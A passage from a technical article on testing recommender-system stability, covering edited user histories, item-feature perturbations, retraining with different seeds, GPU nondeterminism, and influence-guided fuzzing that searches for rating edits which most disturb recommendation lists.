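| Rewrite the description of one product that nobody owns | Only that product moves, and the others keep their order |
| Replace the whole history with that of a customer with different tastes | Most of the list changes |

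A relation that sounds obvious can be false. The third, for example, holds only if each product's score depends on nothing but the user's history and that product's own description. If the recommender also compares products with one another, changing one product's description can change the scores of others.

Adding a kitchen item to the history does not always raise the scores of other kitchen items. In the averaging recommender, an insertion raises a candidate's score only if the candidate is more similar to the new item than to the existing average. The blender starts at 0.62, so adding an item with a similarity of 0.7 raises its score, and adding one with a similarity of 0.5 lowers it. A test that required a rise in both cases would report the second as a bug, even though the program works as designed.

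Michiels and colleagues include a relation that contradicts the usual idea of stability. They copy each user in a small artificial dataset and either delete 10% of the copy's interactions or replace them with random items. They then train a model on the originals and copies together, and require every copy to get a different top-k list from its original. For ordinary top-k algorithms, 77 of 92 runs passed with deletion and 79 of 92 with replacement. For sequential algorithms, two of four runs passed in both versions. They interpret failures as a sign of weak personalization, whereas identical lists would pass a stability test.

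Their relation is useful for finding algorithms that give everyone much the same list, but it seems too strict as a general requirement, because there is nothing obviously wrong with a top-5 list that stays the same when one purchase in ten is removed. Replacing the whole history is a fairer test of whether the recommender uses it. *When History Misleads* replaces each history with three from other users, matched on the category of the request, the length of the history and its rough mix of categories. Without this matching, the list might change merely because the new history is longer.

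An algorithm can also satisfy a weak relation for a bad reason. BPRMF, for example, passed the check that new users receive recommendations but failed the check on new interactions, which led Michiels and colleagues to discover that it was giving random recommendations to users it had not seen in training. *Metamorphic Evaluation of ChatGPT as a Recommender System* (2024) applies the same approach to a language model.

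### Results from edited histories

Most published fixed-model tests report only accuracy, but Klenitskiy, Volodkevich and colleagues (2024) also compared the recommended lists in *Does It Look Sequential?*. They trained two sequential models, SASRec and GRU4Rec, on 15 datasets. Without retraining, they then shuffled the order of each test user's history and compared the new top-10 lists with the old ones. They repeated this with five seeds. The table below shows some of the results for SASRec. Its last column gives the largest average number of original items that could have stayed in the top 10, given the mean Jaccard similarity.

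| Dataset | Change in NDCG@10 | Jaccard@10 | Items kept out of 10, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam (games) | −12% | 0.59 | 7.4 |
| RetailRocket (shopping) | −2% | 0.47 | 6.4 |
| Yelp (local businesses) | +5% | 0.37 | 5.4 |
| Beauty (shopping) | −43% | 0.24 | 3.9 |
| 30Music (music) | −92% | 0.12 | 2.1 |

On RetailRocket, more than a third of the average list changed while accuracy barely moved. On Yelp, nearly half the list changed and accuracy rose. In fixed-model tests too, accuracy is therefore a poor substitute for comparing the lists.

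Shuffling a user's whole history is a large perturbation, and Klenitskiy and colleagues used it to evaluate datasets. They took a Jaccard similarity above 1/3 between the recommendations before and after shuffling as a sign that the order of interactions carries little information in that dataset. In a stability test, the same high similarity would be a good result. Which interpretation is right depends on whether order should matter, and it matters more for episodes of a series than for restaurants.

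One of their results shows why the history swap in step 3 is necessary. On Foursquare, a dataset of visits to places, GRU4Rec had a Jaccard similarity of 1.00 and lost no accuracy, but it was much less accurate than SASRec to begin with, with an NDCG@10 of 0.060 compared with 0.224. GRU4Rec's recommendations apparently didn't depend on the order of visits, and may not have depended on most of the history either.

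The music result needs some caution. Histories in 30Music average 517 interactions, but the models read at most 128. If the histories were shuffled before being cut to that length, the shuffling would also have replaced most of the items the models read.

Other studies make smaller edits but report only accuracy. *Quality-Aware Collaborative Multi-Positive Contrastive Learning for Sequential Recommendation* (2026) trains its models on clean data, then edits the test histories with keep, delete and insert operations in a ratio of 4:3:3. This is a heavy edit, because the histories in its three datasets average between 8 and 10 interactions. TCLARec, one of the more robust models, lost only 3.2% to 4.3% of its accuracy, summed over nine metrics. *Learnable Sequence Augmenter for Triplet Contrastive Learning in Sequential Recommendation* (2025) uses the same ratio on test data and finds a noticeable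 loss of accuracy for every model.

The losses in the 2026 study are small partly because of how it measures accuracy. It ranks the held-back item against 99 random items instead of the full catalogue, which has 12,101 items for Beauty. With so few items, the average gap between neighbouring scores is about 120 times as wide, so small changes in the scores are less likely to change the order. A tester who wants to know what users would see should rank every item.

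Random insertions have similar effects. *RaSeRec* (2024) trains on the full data, then lengthens each test history by 10%, 20% or 30% with wrong items. Accuracy drops significantly for all the models. Its method, which looks up similar past histories before recommending, does better with 20% noise than the same model without the lookup does with 10%, at least on Beauty and Sports. *Intent-aware Diffusion with Contrastive Learning for Sequential Recommendation* (2025) inserts 5% to 20% at test time and reports that its model still performs strongly at 20%. These percentages can mislead when histories are short, since 10% of a nine-item history is about one item and 5% is less than one.

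These edits are all random, but when a program chooses which interactions to delete, a single deletion can be enough to change the recommendations. In one experiment in *From Top-1 to Top-K* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026), removing about one film from histories that averaged 95 pushed a chosen item out of the top three in 18% of cases.

Whether a published figure applies here depends on when the noise was added. In *RMBRec*, Cai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) add or remove 10%, 30% or 50% of the records of users viewing products or putting them in their carts. In describing the experiment, they do not specify whether they did so before or after training, and the model uses those records both to train and to make recommendations. If they did so before training, the model could have learned that such records are unreliable, and the result would measure robustness to noisy training data rather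 than to input changes after training.

### RGRecSys

The broadest ready-made toolkit is the one that Ovaisi, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *RGRecSys*, built on top of RecBole, a library of 73 recommendation models. It offers five kinds of test. Three leave the trained model alone:

- measuring accuracy for a subgroup of users, such as women
- changing the mix of users in the test data
- corrupting features of users or items, such as a user's age

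The other two corrupt or delete training interactions and then retrain.

Of the three fixed-model tests, only the feature test changes users' input, while the other two change which users are included in the evaluation. The tester picks a feature and either replaces it with a random value, as if the user had lied, or changes it to a value within a set distance of the true one, as if the system had estimated it slightly wrong. The toolkit applies this test only to test data because, as Ovaisi and colleagues point out, companies retrain their models infrequently, so features have time to become corrupted between retrainings.

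Their example uses 100,000 film ratings from 943 users. They changed each test user's age by up to 10%, so a 30-year-old could become anywhere from 27 to 33. They then measured the change in AUC, the probability that a model scores an item the user liked above one the user did not, for five models that use such features. AUC fell most for a model called DSSM.

The same model was the most robust of the five when Ovaisi and colleagues raised the share of women in the test set from 26% to 50%. So a recommender can be the most robust in one test and the least robust in another, which is a good reason to distrust any overall robustness ranking. The researchers warn that one dataset and a few trials are not enough for strong conclusions. RGRecSys reports changes in accuracy, not in the recommendation lists, so anyone who wants to measure stability with it has to save the lists and compare them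 separately.

### Item text and images

Editing an item's description takes one extra step, because recommenders that use text or images normally convert them into vectors in advance and store the vectors. The tester has to run the edited description through the same encoder and replace the stored vector, or the edit never reaches the model.

Many published tests remove or scramble the information instead of altering it slightly. *Sequential Modality Dropout for Robust Multi-Modal Sequential Recommendation* (2026) compares accuracy with and without item text on a dataset of scientific products. Without text, the models kept between 18% and 94% of their hit rate (how often the right item makes the top ten). One model, tested in four product domains, kept 40% to 73% of its hit rate without text and 67% to 89% without images. The paper's explanation is that the text includes product names, which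 images don't provide.

A high figure in such a test may only mean that the model makes little use of the description. *Beyond Modality Harmony* (2026) shows this by shuffling the image features of up to 30% of items. LayerGCN's accuracy did not change, because it uses no images. Another model, FREEDOM, lost at most 0.8%, because images have a weight of only 0.1 in the part of the model that relates items to each other. The paper's own model was more accurate than LayerGCN at every level of shuffling. This experiment shuffled the features in both training and use, so it is not a fixed-model test, but the same caution applies to such tests. *Are Multimodal Embeddings Truly Beneficial for Recommendation?* (2025) also found that two classic models, VBPR and BM3, performed about as well when meaningless vectors replaced the descriptions.

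Some experiments retrain only part of the system. *Is Serving-Time Language-Model Inference Necessary for Recommendation?* (2026) swaps text vectors between items at random, so a lipstick might get the description of a shampoo. The main sequential model stays fixed, but the researchers refit a small component that decides how much weight the text gets. Over ten random swaps, Recall@10 fell by about 16% on Beauty and Sports and 18% on Toys. Refitting also reduced the text's weight, for example from 0.41 to 0.21 on Toys. A fully frozen system could not have made this adjustment, so its recall would probably have fallen further.

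Noise with a small variance can still be large relative to these vectors. *IGDMRec* (2025) adds random noise with a variance of 0.0001 (a standard deviation of 0.01) to every number in the image and text features. Its accuracy drops by 14% on baby products, 11% on sports goods and 31% on clothing. In a vector of 4,096 numbers, this noise has a length of about $0.01 \times \sqrt{4096} = 0.64$. If the original vector has length 1, the noise is about 64% as long as the vector. Reports should therefore state the size of the noise relative to the vector.

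An online shop is more likely to want to know whether rewording a product description or recompressing its photo would rearrange the lists. Because the product is the same, the lists should hardly change, so a failure is easy to interpret. *Text-Guided Visual Representation Learning for Robust Multimodal E-Commerce Recommendation* (2026) runs a similar test, degrading product photos in steps and comparing the hit rate at each step with the hit rate for clean photos. To turn this into a stability test, the tester would save the top-k lists at each step and compare them with the lists for clean photos. The tester could also delete the photos altogether as a control. If the lists still don't change, the model is not using the photos, and its stability under mild damage is not evidence of robustness.

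## Retraining on slightly changed data

Retraining tests are harder to interpret than fixed-model tests, because the random choices in training can replace most of a list by themselves.

### Feeding predictions back as ratings

The earliest test of this kind, by Adomavicius and Zhang, uses star ratings. As described earlier, it adds a random sample of the system's own predictions to the training data, retrains the system and measures how far its other predictions move. Let $P_1$ and $P_2$ be the predictions before and after retraining, and $n$ the number of user-item pairs that have a prediction in both. The mean absolute shift (MAS) and the root mean squared shift (RMSS) are

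$$\text{MAS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(u,i)} |P_1(u,i) - P_2(u,i)|, \qquad \text{RMSS} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(u,i)} \big(P_1(u,i) - P_2(u,i)\big)^2}$$

If four predictions move by 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5 stars, the mean absolute shift is 0.20 and the RMSS is 0.26. Squaring gives large shifts more weight, so the RMSS is never smaller than the mean absolute shift. Adomavicius and Zhang describe an RMSS of 0.47 as an average shift of 0.47 stars, but the mean absolute shift could be well below that.

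They tested four algorithms on film ratings from 1 to 5 stars. SVD describes each user and each film with 20 numbers learned from all the ratings. The baseline adds a user's typical deviation and a film's typical deviation to the overall average. The other two are neighbourhood methods. One predicts a rating from the 20 most similar users who rated the same film, and the other from the 20 most similar films. The table shows the RMSS for each algorithm.

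| | MovieLens 1M (sample) | MovieLens 100K | Netflix (sample) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings per user | 134 | 106 | 35 |
| SVD | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Baseline | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Similar films | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Similar users | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

The neighbourhood methods' predictions shifted about three to five times as much as SVD's, although their accuracy was not much worse. On MovieLens 100K, the similar-users method had a typical prediction error less than 3% higher than SVD's, but its predictions shifted 4.6 times as much. *Stability of Collaborative Filtering Recommendation Algorithms*, a seminar abstract on the same line of research, reports this pattern for six algorithms on four datasets.

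A likely reason is that the set of neighbours can change abruptly. Once the tester adds predicted ratings, users who never rated a film count as having rated it, and some of them may displace the original 20 neighbours. SVD fits all the ratings at once, so a few additions have less effect on any one prediction.

Sparse data makes the problem worse. All four algorithms were least stable on the Netflix sample, which has only 1.2% of the possible ratings. When the same researchers thinned their data to a density of about 0.35%, the shift for both neighbourhood methods reached 0.57 stars, while SVD and the baseline stayed between 0.1 and 0.15. However, every algorithm was more stable on the MovieLens 1M sample than on MovieLens 100K, even though the 1M sample is less dense (4.5% compared with 6.3%). The order of stability across the datasets matches the number of ratings per user more closely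 than it matches density.

As testers add more predictions, the shift rises steeply until the additions amount to about 20% of the original data. It then slowly falls, because so many ratings that agree with the first model make the second model more similar to it. Adding only the highest or lowest predictions causes larger shifts than adding a random sample. RMSS figures are therefore comparable only if the testers added similar predictions in similar proportions.

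The size of a change in predicted ratings also doesn't reliably show how much the list changes. If a user's predicted ratings for a kettle and a teapot are 4.5 and 4.4 stars, the order stays the same when both fall by 0.4, but the two swap places when the kettle falls by 0.06 and the teapot rises by 0.06. In 2016, *Classification, Ranking, and Top-K Stability of Recommendation Algorithms* introduced separate stability measures for using predictions to classify items as relevant or irrelevant, rank them, and choose the top k. For example, a film whose predicted rating moves from 3.9 to 4.1 stars crosses a four-star threshold for relevance even if its position in the ranking doesn't change.

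### One changed interaction, two models

Oh and colleagues compare ranked lists instead of predicted ratings. Their 2022 protocol has five steps:

1. Use the first 90% of each user's interactions for training and keep the rest for testing.
2. Train a recommender and rank the whole catalogue for every test interaction.
3. Delete, insert or replace one randomly chosen training interaction, then train a second recommender with the same seed and starting weights.
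4. Compare the two rankings for every test interaction and average the similarities.
5. Repeat with different seeds and average again.

The result is the Rank List Sensitivity. If $R_x$ and $R'_x$ are the rankings from the two models for test interaction $x$, then

$$\text{RLS} = \frac{1}{|X_{\text{test}}|}\sum_{x \in X_{\text{test}}} \text{sim}(R_x, R'_x)$$

where sim is either RBO over the whole catalogue or the Jaccard similarity of the top-10 lists. Despite the name, a high RLS means a stable recommender.

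The average is over test interactions, not users. A user with 1,000 interactions contributes 100 comparisons and a user with ten contributes one, so the score mostly describes heavy users. A tester who wants every user to count equally would need to average within each user first. The average also hides a difference between groups of users. Under every type of perturbation Oh and colleagues tested, the lists changed most for the fifth of users whose next choices the model predicted worst.

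The experiments used records of music plays (LastFM, 1.3 million interactions), visits to places (Foursquare, 193,000), Wikipedia edits (142,000) and Reddit posts (134,000). All four models were sequential. LSTM, JODIE and LatentCross are recurrent networks, which read a history one item at a time. TiSASRec weighs all the items in a history against one another and takes into account the time between them.

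After one random deletion, RBO was mostly between 0.75 and 0.95 and occasionally below 0.6. These are the Foursquare results, averaged over three repeats:

| Model | RBO after one deletion | RBO after one replacement |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| JODIE | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| TiSASRec | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| LatentCross | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Accuracy hardly changed after a deletion. No model's MRR changed by more than 0.0009, and the largest change in Recall@10 was 0.0032. LatentCross, the most stable model in most cases, had the lowest MRR and Recall@10 of the four models.

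It is unclear how large a change an RBO of 0.78 represents, because the code may have used a plain average. But Oh and colleagues saw similar drops in the Jaccard similarity of the top-10 lists, so the changes weren't confined to the bottom of the catalogue.

### How one edit reaches every list

Changing one record among 193,000 can affect every user. Oh and colleagues explain this by the way neural networks learn. Training processes the data in small batches and adjusts the model's parameters after each one. A changed record slightly alters the adjustment for its batch, so every later batch starts from slightly different parameters.

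Whether the difference grows can be worked out in a simplified case. In basic gradient descent, each update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_t(\theta_t)$$

where $\theta_t$ is a parameter, $g_t$ is the slope of the error on batch $t$, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Suppose two models differ by a small amount $\delta_t$ and then see the same batch. Subtracting one update from the other gives

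$$\delta_{t+1} \approx (1 - \eta h_t)\,\delta_t$$

where $h_t$ is the curvature of the error, meaning how fast its slope changes as the parameter changes. Positive curvature pulls the models together and negative curvature pushes them apart. With a learning rate of 0.001, as in the experiments of Oh and colleagues, and a curvature of 5, a difference shrinks to 0.7% of its original size in 1,000 updates. With a curvature of −5, it becomes 147 times as large.

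A real network has many parameters and usually has curvature of both signs, so some differences fade while others grow. Training also gives them many updates in which to grow. Betello and colleagues used batches of 4,096, which means about 240 updates per pass for a million interactions, and trained for up to 300 passes. The changed record also affects training again on every pass.

All users share most of these parameters, so everyone's scores shift a little, and near-ties break the other way.

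Deletion and insertion can also change the order or batching of the other records, even with a fixed seed. Programs often shuffle the data before each pass, and shuffling 999 records usually produces a completely different order from shuffling 1,000 with the same seed. Even without shuffling, a deletion moves every later record up one place, which changes where each batch begins and ends. A replacement avoids both problems because it keeps the number of records the same. JODIE's scores, 0.83 after a deletion and 0.94 after a replacement, would fit this explanation, but with three repeats the difference could also be chance.

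Oh and colleagues point out that without a perturbation their two models would be identical. This check is necessary, but it can't detect the reordering, because the number of records changes only when there is an edit.

### Identical data, different seed

The most important control in a retraining test is to keep the data the same and change only the seed. The similarity between the recommendation lists from the two runs is the seed baseline. Betello and colleagues measured it for SASRec and GRU4Rec on four datasets, using one pair of seeds and lists of 20 items.

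| Dataset | SASRec: FRBO | SASRec: NDCG change | GRU4Rec: FRBO | GRU4Rec: NDCG change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | 0.549 | 0.5% | 0.311 | 2.5% |
| MovieLens 100K | 0.466 | 0.3% | 0.337 | 0.1% |
| Foursquare Tokyo | 0.418 | 0.02% | 0.210 | 3.4% |
| Foursquare New York | 0.398 | 0.3% | 0.110 | 0.1% |

The Jaccard similarity between the two lists was highest for SASRec on MovieLens 1M, at 0.569, which means they shared at most 14.5 of 20 items on average. It was lowest for GRU4Rec on Foursquare New York, at 0.083, which means at most about three shared items on average. A developer comparing the two GRU4Rec models by NDCG would have seen a difference of only 0.1%.

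They then removed ten interactions from the beginning, middle or end of each user's training history and retrained with the same seed as the reference model. This table compares the FRBO scores with the seed baselines.

| Comparison with the reference model | SASRec, MovieLens 1M | GRU4Rec, Foursquare New York |
|---|---|---|
| New seed, nothing removed | 0.549 | 0.110 |
| Same seed, ten earliest removed | 0.399 | 0.105 |
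| Same seed, ten middle removed | 0.385 | 0.110 |
| Same seed, ten latest removed | 0.080 | 0.089 |

On MovieLens, removing the earliest items changed the lists more than a new seed did, so the missing data probably mattered. Removing the latest items changed the lists drastically and lowered NDCG by 56%. On Foursquare New York, removing the earliest or middle items took out nearly 5% of the dataset but gave almost exactly the same FRBO as using a new seed on complete data.

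GRU4Rec may be extremely sensitive to missing data, but this test can't show it. As the first row shows, the lists from two ordinary training runs already have so little in common that an edit can barely lower the score, so 0.105 is not good evidence of sensitivity. The 7.4% drop in NDCG after removing the latest items is a clearer sign of an effect than the drop in FRBO from 0.110 to 0.089.

Betello and colleagues mark all six removal scores as statistically significant, including the score of 0.110, which equals the seed baseline. Presumably their test compared the lists with the reference model's lists, which would score 1. Comparing them with the seed baseline would be more informative, but it would require more than one pair of seeds, because a single pair doesn't show how much the baseline varies.

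### What a fixed-seed result shows

Oh and colleagues fixed the seed so that only the data could explain a difference between the two models. If everything else really is the same, the edit caused the change. But if retraining on the same data with a new seed changes the lists as much, many trivial disturbances would probably have done so too, and we learn little about the particular interaction.

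To see why a fixed seed doesn't remove the randomness, write the score of an item after training on data $D$ with seed $z$ as

$$s(D,z) = m(D) + \epsilon(D,z)$$

Here $m(D)$ is the average score over all possible seeds and $\epsilon$ is how far this particular run deviates from it. If $D'$ is the edited data, the change in a fixed-seed test is

$$s(D',z) - s(D,z) = \big[m(D') - m(D)\big] + \big[\epsilon(D',z) - \epsilon(D,z)\big]$$

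The first bracket is the lasting effect of the edit, the part that would survive averaging over seeds. Fixing the seed is supposed to make the second bracket zero. It can't do so if the edit sends training down a different path, because $\epsilon$ depends on the data as well as the seed. If the deviations have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between the two datasets, the second bracket has a standard deviation of

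$$\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

The noise cancels completely when $\rho = 1$, and when $\rho = 0$ it is as large as if the tester had changed the seed too. The results for GRU4Rec on Foursquare New York look much closer to $\rho = 0$.

Averaging over seeds can isolate the lasting effect, but it takes many training runs. Suppose an edit changes an item's average score by 0.01, and scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05. With $\rho = 0$, reducing the standard error of the difference to half the effect takes 200 runs on each dataset. For most users, the lasting effect of deleting one record in a million is probably far smaller than 0.01.

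Fixed-seed tests are still useful. If early edits repeatedly change the lists more than late ones under the same seeds, the position of the edit must matter. A fixed-seed score also fairly describes how sensitive one training run is, but it doesn't show that a particular customer's click determines what everyone else sees.

For a service that retrains every night with a new seed, the most relevant comparison changes both the data and the seed. Three comparisons together cover most questions:

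| Data | Seed | What the similarity measures |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Different | The seed baseline |
| Edited | Same | How far an edit can push one training run |
| Edited | Different | How much users' lists change after the edit and an ordinary retraining |

If the last similarity is no lower than the seed baseline, there is no sign that the edit adds to the usual turnover. A useful extra control is a meaningless disturbance, such as adding 0.0000001 to one starting weight with the data and seed unchanged. If this changes the lists as much as deleting an interaction does, the content of the interaction was not important.

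Oh and colleagues did not report a seed baseline, and the figures from Betello and colleagues can't substitute for one because the two studies used different models, datasets and measures. It is therefore unclear how much of the instability in the 2022 results is specific to the edited interactions.

### Newer results on seeds

Similar instability appears in other ranking systems. In *From Benchmarks to the Bench*, Qiu, Xu and Wang (2026) trained the same model three times to predict which drugs act on which proteins, changing only the random seed. The models performed similarly on test data. But on a separate catalogue of 468 molecules and 469 proteins, the top-10 lists from two different seeds shared an average of only 2.2 molecules or 1.9 proteins. This was about ten times the overlap expected by chance (0.2), but about eight of the ten candidates still changed. For the pairs with laboratory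 measurements, no seed was clearly better at finding active candidates.

The lists can also vary when only part of the randomness does. Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (2026), in *Link Prediction or Perdition*, studied models that fill in missing facts in a knowledge graph, for example by ranking the diseases a drug might treat. They gave each random part of training its own seed, then varied one at a time over five values:

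- the starting weights
- the order of the training data
- the choice of negative examples, which are false facts that the model learns to score low
- dropout

They also varied the hardware. Each source of variation alone caused about as much instability as any other, and varying them all together did not cause much more. This would be expected if training amplifies small differences to a similar size, whatever their source. A tester who holds four of the five sources constant may therefore barely reduce the instability.

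Méroué and colleagues introduce a stricter measure for comparing more than two runs. Consistency@k is the share of the list that appears in every run:

$$\text{Consistency@}k = \frac{|L_1 \cap L_2 \cap \dots \cap L_n|}{k}$$

where $L_1, \dots, L_n$ are the top-k lists from the $n$ runs. It is useful for finding recommendations that don't depend on the seed, but it can only fall as runs are added, so scores from three and ten seeds are not comparable. They also found that a higher MRR doesn't guarantee greater stability.

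Recent recommender papers that use several seeds usually report only accuracy. *MLPs are Efficient Distilled Generative Recommenders* (2026) gives NDCG@10 values of 0.0333, 0.0332 and 0.0331 for three seeds on a dataset of musical instruments.

Accuracy sometimes varies more than this. In *Beyond Semantic IDs* (2026), the Recall@10 of the recommender TIGER ranged from 0.284 to 0.305 over seven seeds on MovieLens 1M. The paper's own method beat TIGER with every seed, but by an average of 0.011, just over half that range. If each model had been run only once, with different seeds, TIGER could have come out ahead. According to *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (2025), a critique of recommender evaluation, most studies still report just one run.

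### When the same seed gives a different model

Even with every seed fixed, two training runs may produce different models, because rounding makes a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums into parts, and the order in which it combines the partial results can vary from run to run. If these rounding errors grew at the rate in the earlier example, a difference of 0.0000001 would reach 0.01 after about 2,300 updates, or ten passes through MovieLens 1M.

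Morin and Willetts (2020) measured the effect of GPU noise on image classifiers in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*. With the starting weights and data order fixed, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.02 between runs, compared with 0.027 when the seeds varied too. GPU noise alone therefore accounted for 74% of the standard deviation, or about 55% of the variance. The experiments used 2020 software, so the effect may be larger or smaller today.

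Software such as PyTorch has settings that make calculations deterministic, but *EigenAI* (2026), a paper on reproducible AI output, warns that they cover only some operations. They also don't ensure identical results across different hardware. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that models trained on two types of GPU can have similar accuracy but make very different predictions. *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025) describes earlier work in which fixing the random seeds reproduced the results exactly on one machine but not on another.

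Hardware differences can easily spoil a retraining test. If a computing cluster uses one type of GPU to train on the original data and another to train on the edited data, the two models' recommendation lists may differ for reasons unrelated to the edit.

### What to hold fixed

- Every random choice. One seed may not control all of them, so check the starting weights, data order, negative examples and dropout separately. *Beyond Semantic IDs* notes that the same seed number doesn't produce the same random draws in different model architectures.
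- The order of the data. Shuffle once for each pass, save the result, and leave an empty slot where the deleted record was.
- The rules for filtering. Oh and colleagues leave out users with fewer than ten interactions. If a tester applies such a rule after the edit, deleting one record from a user with exactly ten removes all ten.
- The length of training. Betello and colleagues stop when NDCG@20 has not improved for 50 passes. An edit can change when this happens, and then the two models differ in how long they trained as well as in their data. Using the original model's number of passes for both avoids this.
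- The test histories. Both models should receive the same ones, or the result will mix the effect of retraining with the effect of a changed input.
- Item numbering and tie-breaking. If tied items appear in the order in which the program read them, an edit can change the list without changing a single score. *Tie Handling Is Part of the Evaluation Protocol* (2026) tests for this by holding the scores fixed and changing only how ties break.
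- The machine, the type of GPU and the software versions, with deterministic settings switched on.

Before editing the data, the tester should train the model twice with the same data and seed. The two runs should produce identical recommendation lists. If they don't, the similarity between the lists is the highest score the tester can reasonably expect after an edit, and the tester should report it alongside the seed baseline.

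### How many runs to make

Three seeds are common but don't give much precision. *Diagnosing LLM-based Rerankers in Cold-Start Recommender Systems* (2026) uses three and acknowledges that ten or more would give narrower confidence intervals for about three times the computation. Going from three runs to ten shrinks a standard 95% interval from about 2.5 standard deviations either side of the mean to about 0.7.

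One practical retraining test is to train five models on the original data and five on edited data, with a different seed for each model and a different random edit for each edited model. The tester compares every pair of models and calculates the average similarity within the groups minus the average similarity between them. If the edits matter, this difference should be positive.

To check whether the gap could be chance, the tester can divide the same ten models into two groups of five in all 126 possible ways and calculate the gap each time, which requires no extra training. If the real division gives the largest gap, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 126, or 0.8%. With three models in each group there are only ten divisions, so the real division has a 10% probability of giving the largest gap by chance. With four in each group there are 35 divisions and the minimum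 probability is 2.9%, so the check needs at least four models per group to meet the usual 5% standard.

Betello and colleagues averaged 1.5 hours per run on a single NVIDIA RTX 3090. At that rate, the ten-model test would take 15 hours for one recommender on one dataset, and 120 hours for their two recommenders on four datasets. Testing another type of edit would add 7.5 hours per recommender and dataset, because the five original models can be reused.

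A few dozen runs with random edits may be enough to show what typically happens. Finding the single deletion that changes the lists most is much harder. Trying each one in a dataset of 100,000 interactions would take 17 years at 1.5 hours a run, even with only one seed.

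## Searching for the small change that alters most recommendations

Random edits will probably miss the most damaging change because there are so many possible changes. The MovieLens 100K dataset has ratings from 943 users on 1,682 films. A tester who adds one rating can pick any user, any film and any of five values. Shriver and colleagues count about 8 million possibilities, or 7.4 million after leaving out films the user has already rated. Testing each one requires retraining, and there are at least $10^{60}$ combinations of ten added ratings.

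Suppose one addition in a thousand would badly disturb the lists. If a fraction $q$ of edits is harmful, the probability that $n$ random edits include at least one of them is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

With 100 random additions, that is only 9.5%. For a 95% chance, the tester needs about 3,000 retrained models.

Stability therefore has an average and a worst case. If $S(e)$ is the average similarity of users' lists before and after edit $e$, and $E$ is the set of edits the tester allows, then

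$$S_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E} S(e), \qquad S_{\text{worst}} = \min_{e \in E} S(e)$$

Random edits estimate the average well, but the lowest score among them usually overstates worst-case stability.

The average effect of small changes is the better guide to accidents such as stray clicks. The worst case matters if someone might disturb the system on purpose. In *Towards Robust Recommendation*, a survey of attacks and defences, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) note that attacks on a whole recommender demand more of the attacker than attacks that promote one item. Attacks on the whole system are therefore rarer in practice, but researchers often use them to evaluate robustness. A harmful edit is also useful for debugging, because developers can reproduce it and trace its effects.

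### Influence-guided fuzzing

Fuzzing tests software by running it on many automatically generated, often unexpected inputs. Shriver and colleagues narrow the search by estimating which parts of the data most influence the recommendations. The tester needs access to the training data but not to the model's internals.

1. Train the recommender and produce a top-k list for every user.
2. Use the lists and the training data to estimate influence.
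3. Edit a few ratings where the estimates suggest a large effect.
4. Retrain and produce the lists again.
5. Average the change over all users and compare it with a threshold.

They estimate four kinds of influence:

| Influence of | Estimate | Example of an edit |
|---|---|---|
| A user | Number of users whose lists include something this user rated | Remove ratings by the most influential user |
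| An item | Number of users who rated it and received a list | Add ratings to the least influential item |
| An attribute, such as a genre | Number of places in the lists that go to items with it | Add low ratings to the item whose genres have the most influence |
| A rating value | Number of recommended items with an average rating close to it | Add random ratings to items with that average |

If every user receives a list, an item's influence is simply the number of people who rated it.

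They tested this on MovieLens 100K with four algorithms. User-User and Item-Item are neighbourhood methods based on similar users and similar films respectively, FunkSVD is a form of SVD, and LightFM also uses genres. For each algorithm, strategy and number of edits (1, 10 or 100), they generated 100 sets of edits and retrained on each. They then calculated TopOut, the share of users whose first recommendation dropped out of the top ten.

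The strategy based on rating values caused the largest changes. One addition chosen this way disturbed the User-User recommender 128 times as much as a random addition. After ten such additions, 44% of FunkSVD's users lost their top recommendation, more than 40,000 times the share with random additions.

A likely reason is that the most influential rating value for FunkSVD was 5.0. A film can average almost 5 stars only if nearly all its ratings are 5s, which usually means it has few ratings. Adding one 1-star rating lowers a film's average from 5.0 to 3.7 if it has two 5-star ratings, but by less than 0.02 if it has 200 ratings averaging 4.3. If films with few ratings top many users' lists, a few new ratings can remove them.

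For testers who don't know which algorithm a system uses, Shriver and colleagues built a portfolio from the four strategies that add ratings, taking each new rating from the next strategy in turn. The table shows the mean TopOut over 100 sets of edits.

| Algorithm | Added ratings | Random | Portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-User | 10 | 0.003 | 0.036 |
| User-User | 100 | 0.031 | 0.258 |
| Item-Item | 10 | 0.0024 | 0.0002 |
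| Item-Item | 100 | 0.027 | 0.009 |
| FunkSVD | 10 | 0.00001 | 0.131 |
| FunkSVD | 100 | 0.053 | 0.769 |
| LightFM | 10 | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| LightFM | 100 | 0.011 | 0.018 |

For FunkSVD, ten chosen ratings removed the top recommendation of about 123 of the 943 users (0.131). The ratio of 40,000 is very imprecise because the random figure of 0.00001 corresponds to a single user across all 100 sets, and one more affected user would have halved the ratio. The difference between 0.131 and almost zero is much more informative.

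LightFM's results for random ratings look suspicious, because 100 random ratings changed the recommendation lists no more than ten did. Most of that 1% change may come from randomness in training. Retraining on unchanged data would show whether it does.

On Item-Item, the portfolio did worse than random edits. It contained only strategies that add ratings, none of which worked well on this algorithm. Removing ratings by the most influential user caused up to 6.3 times as much disturbance as random removals, and changing that user's ratings to the lowest value caused up to 13.4 times as much as random changes of the same kind. A portfolio for an unknown algorithm should therefore include strategies that add, remove and change ratings.

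The portfolio figures are also averages over 100 sets. A tester interested in the worst case should report the most damaging set as well, which requires no further retraining.

### CASPER

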